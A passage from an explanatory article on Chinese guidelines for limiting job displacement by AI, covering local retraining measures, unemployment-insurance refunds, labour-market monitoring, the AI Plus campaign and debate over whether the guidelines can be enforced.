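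The courses also vary in content. Shanghai offers a 40-hour course for people who promote AI products, with no more than half of it online. This may help a salesperson, but it would not qualify a laid-off translator to work as an engineer. Shenzhen links training more closely to jobs. To get official support for leading a training network, a company must be able to involve at least five other companies, and the network must be able to offer at least 300 jobs.

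Suqian, a city in northern Jiangsu, shows what individual help might look like. In July 2026 it announced eight measures for people who had lost their jobs to technology, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *宿迁市推出八项措施促进新型就业困难人员就业* (2026). Officials keep a register of these people and offer each one careers session, one explanation of available policies, five job leads, and one training course or work placement. Those registered can also get cheap premises or a free market stall. The city will give them priority for temporary public jobs, such as looking after rivers, helping to direct traffic and handling parcels.

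This is quick, practical help for someone who needs an income, and the register could give Suqian a count of displaced workers, which China otherwise lacks. But few of the jobs would use a programmer's or an accountant's skills.

### Money

The General Office set no budget for buffer periods, retraining or income support, and relies mostly on existing funds. The main fund for employers is unemployment insurance, which refunds part of a company's contributions if it dismissed few or no people in the previous year. Large companies can recover up to 30% and smaller ones up to 60%, according to Xinhua's *支持企业稳岗扩岗 政策“两延续一优化”* (2026). They can spend the money on retraining staff for other posts, but also on wages, insurance or ordinary production costs.

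The refund is too small to change most decisions about AI. Suppose a company has 100 employees, each earning 8,000 yuan a month, and its unemployment insurance contributions are 1% of pay. It would contribute 96,000 yuan a year, and a 60% refund would return 57,600 yuan. Replacing ten employees with software would save it 960,000 yuan a year in wages, nearly 17 times as much. Companies with up to 30 insured employees can cut up to 20% of them and still claim the refund, so a translation agency with 30 employees could dismiss six and remain eligible.

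Companies can also receive up to 1,500 yuan for each recent graduate or registered unemployed young person they hire, if they sign a labour contract and pay three months of social insurance. The payment is a fraction of one month's salary in most cities, so it might sway an undecided employer but is unlikely to reverse a hiring freeze.

Zhang Ying argues that companies should bear more of the cost of replacing staff with AI. The employer keeps the savings, while the workers lose income and the public pays for benefits and retraining. Economists call such costs to others a negative externality, and a common remedy is to make whoever causes them pay. In the guidelines, the General Office only encourages companies to contribute, by offering notice and support, and does not propose a tax or levy on automation.

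### Monitoring

The General Office ordered a special survey of AI's effect on jobs. Officials should track how widely employers use AI, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills changes. They should share data between departments and build early-warning models to detect trouble in a region or industry. They also have to include job losses from AI in their emergency plans for large-scale unemployment.

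This could be one of the most useful parts of the guidelines, because researchers in China have had to rely heavily on job advertisements. Jiangsu plans to look for early signs of trouble in data on recruitment, utilities, lending and wage payments. A factory that uses as much electricity as before but pays less in wages may have automated. Electricity use would reveal little about a translation agency. Wage records would be more informative there, but neither source would show the orders a freelancer has lost.

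The province's plan also strengthens its response to large layoffs, with regular and emergency reports on changes in companies' staffing. These reports should help with sudden closures but are less suited to the quiet cuts that Chinese companies often prefer. Detecting those would require tracking total employment at each company for several months and comparing it with sales.

### The guidelines and AI Plus

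The first task in the General Office's guidelines begins with an order to implement AI Plus in depth. The office asks eastern provinces to develop core AI industries, and central and western provinces to take on related work such as data labelling and making smart devices. It wants small businesses to have cheaper and simpler AI tools. It also supports using AI for job matching, interviews and labour arbitration, which could reduce clerical and recruitment work in the offices that help the unemployed.

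The guidelines therefore keep the AI campaign's goal of spreading AI throughout the economy, but the government now asks officials to consider employment as they pursue it. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) described them as in line with the June employment plan, which also promoted AI Plus. Xinhua announced the guidelines alongside figures on the AI industry's growth, including its more than 6,200 companies.

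Some official and academic advisers want more selective adoption of AI. Wei Qijia, a researcher at the state planning agency's National Information Center, suggested regulating unnecessary job displacement that brings no corresponding social benefit, Yicai Global reported. His proposal would separate uses of AI that benefit society from those that mainly save an employer a little money. He also warned against exaggerating AI's effect on employment.

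The difference can be large. Suppose a company pays ten telephone agents a total of 800,000 yuan a year and replaces them with a chatbot that costs 700,000 yuan a year to run. The company saves 100,000 yuan a year. If the agents are out of work for six months and then find equally productive jobs, they produce 400,000 yuan less in the first year. Society is 300,000 yuan worse off that year and needs three more years of the same saving to break even. If the chatbot cost only 100,000 yuan a year, society would be 300,000 yuan better off in the first year, although the agents would still need help.

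Wei's idea would be hard to enforce. Officials would have to estimate the savings, the quality of the service and how long workers would be unemployed, and the company would know much more than they did about most of this. A government could much more easily apply the test to projects it subsidises, by refusing money for automation that barely lowers costs but removes many jobs. The closest provision in the guidelines is that officials should steer resources for innovation towards the uses that create the most employment.

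At the 2026 Bund Summit in Shanghai, the labour economist Cai Fang also called for institutions and policies to be in place before the main effects arrive. He wants the government to develop services where output per worker is still low but demand rises strongly as prices fall or incomes grow. Such services can employ many people. Elderly care may be one of them, if families or public insurance can pay for it.

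### Whether the guidelines have force

Zhang and Fan describe the guidelines as an attempt to move from responding to layoffs to limiting displacement. This is arguably a real change. According to Zhang Ying, no earlier State Council document had treated AI's effect on employment as a separate subject. By recommending a buffer period, the General Office also tacitly accepted that some people will lose their jobs because of large-scale use of AI. An assessment takes place before approval, when officials can still delay or redesign a project.

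Zhang Ying considers the assessment the most important provision. He thinks it could become a real barrier once ministries write detailed rules, because it is part of an existing review. The guidelines can also influence how officials distribute money and how judges view a company's duties.

The argument against the guidelines is that they don't require anyone to do anything specific. Zhang Ying himself points out that the provisions on pace, buffers and assessment encourage and guide companies but don't create duties for them. The provisions include no method for assessing projects and no penalty for ignoring an assessment's results.

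Like the October guidelines, the AI Plus Opinions have no penalties, yet officials across China acted on them. But the Opinions included percentage targets, and many companies expected to save money by following them. The October guidelines call for restraint, which can cost companies money and cause cities to lose investment.

The guidelines are therefore likely to matter most where officials already make decisions, as in public investment, state-owned companies and transport permits. They place almost no new obligations on private employers. Zhang Ying expects this to change within one or two years, as ministries and local governments start requiring companies to carry out employment assessments. To protect workers, those rules would need at least a threshold for job losses, a minimum notice period, and a consequence for companies that ignore them. Jiangsu's November provisions on assessment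 and monitoring mainly give new duties to officials.
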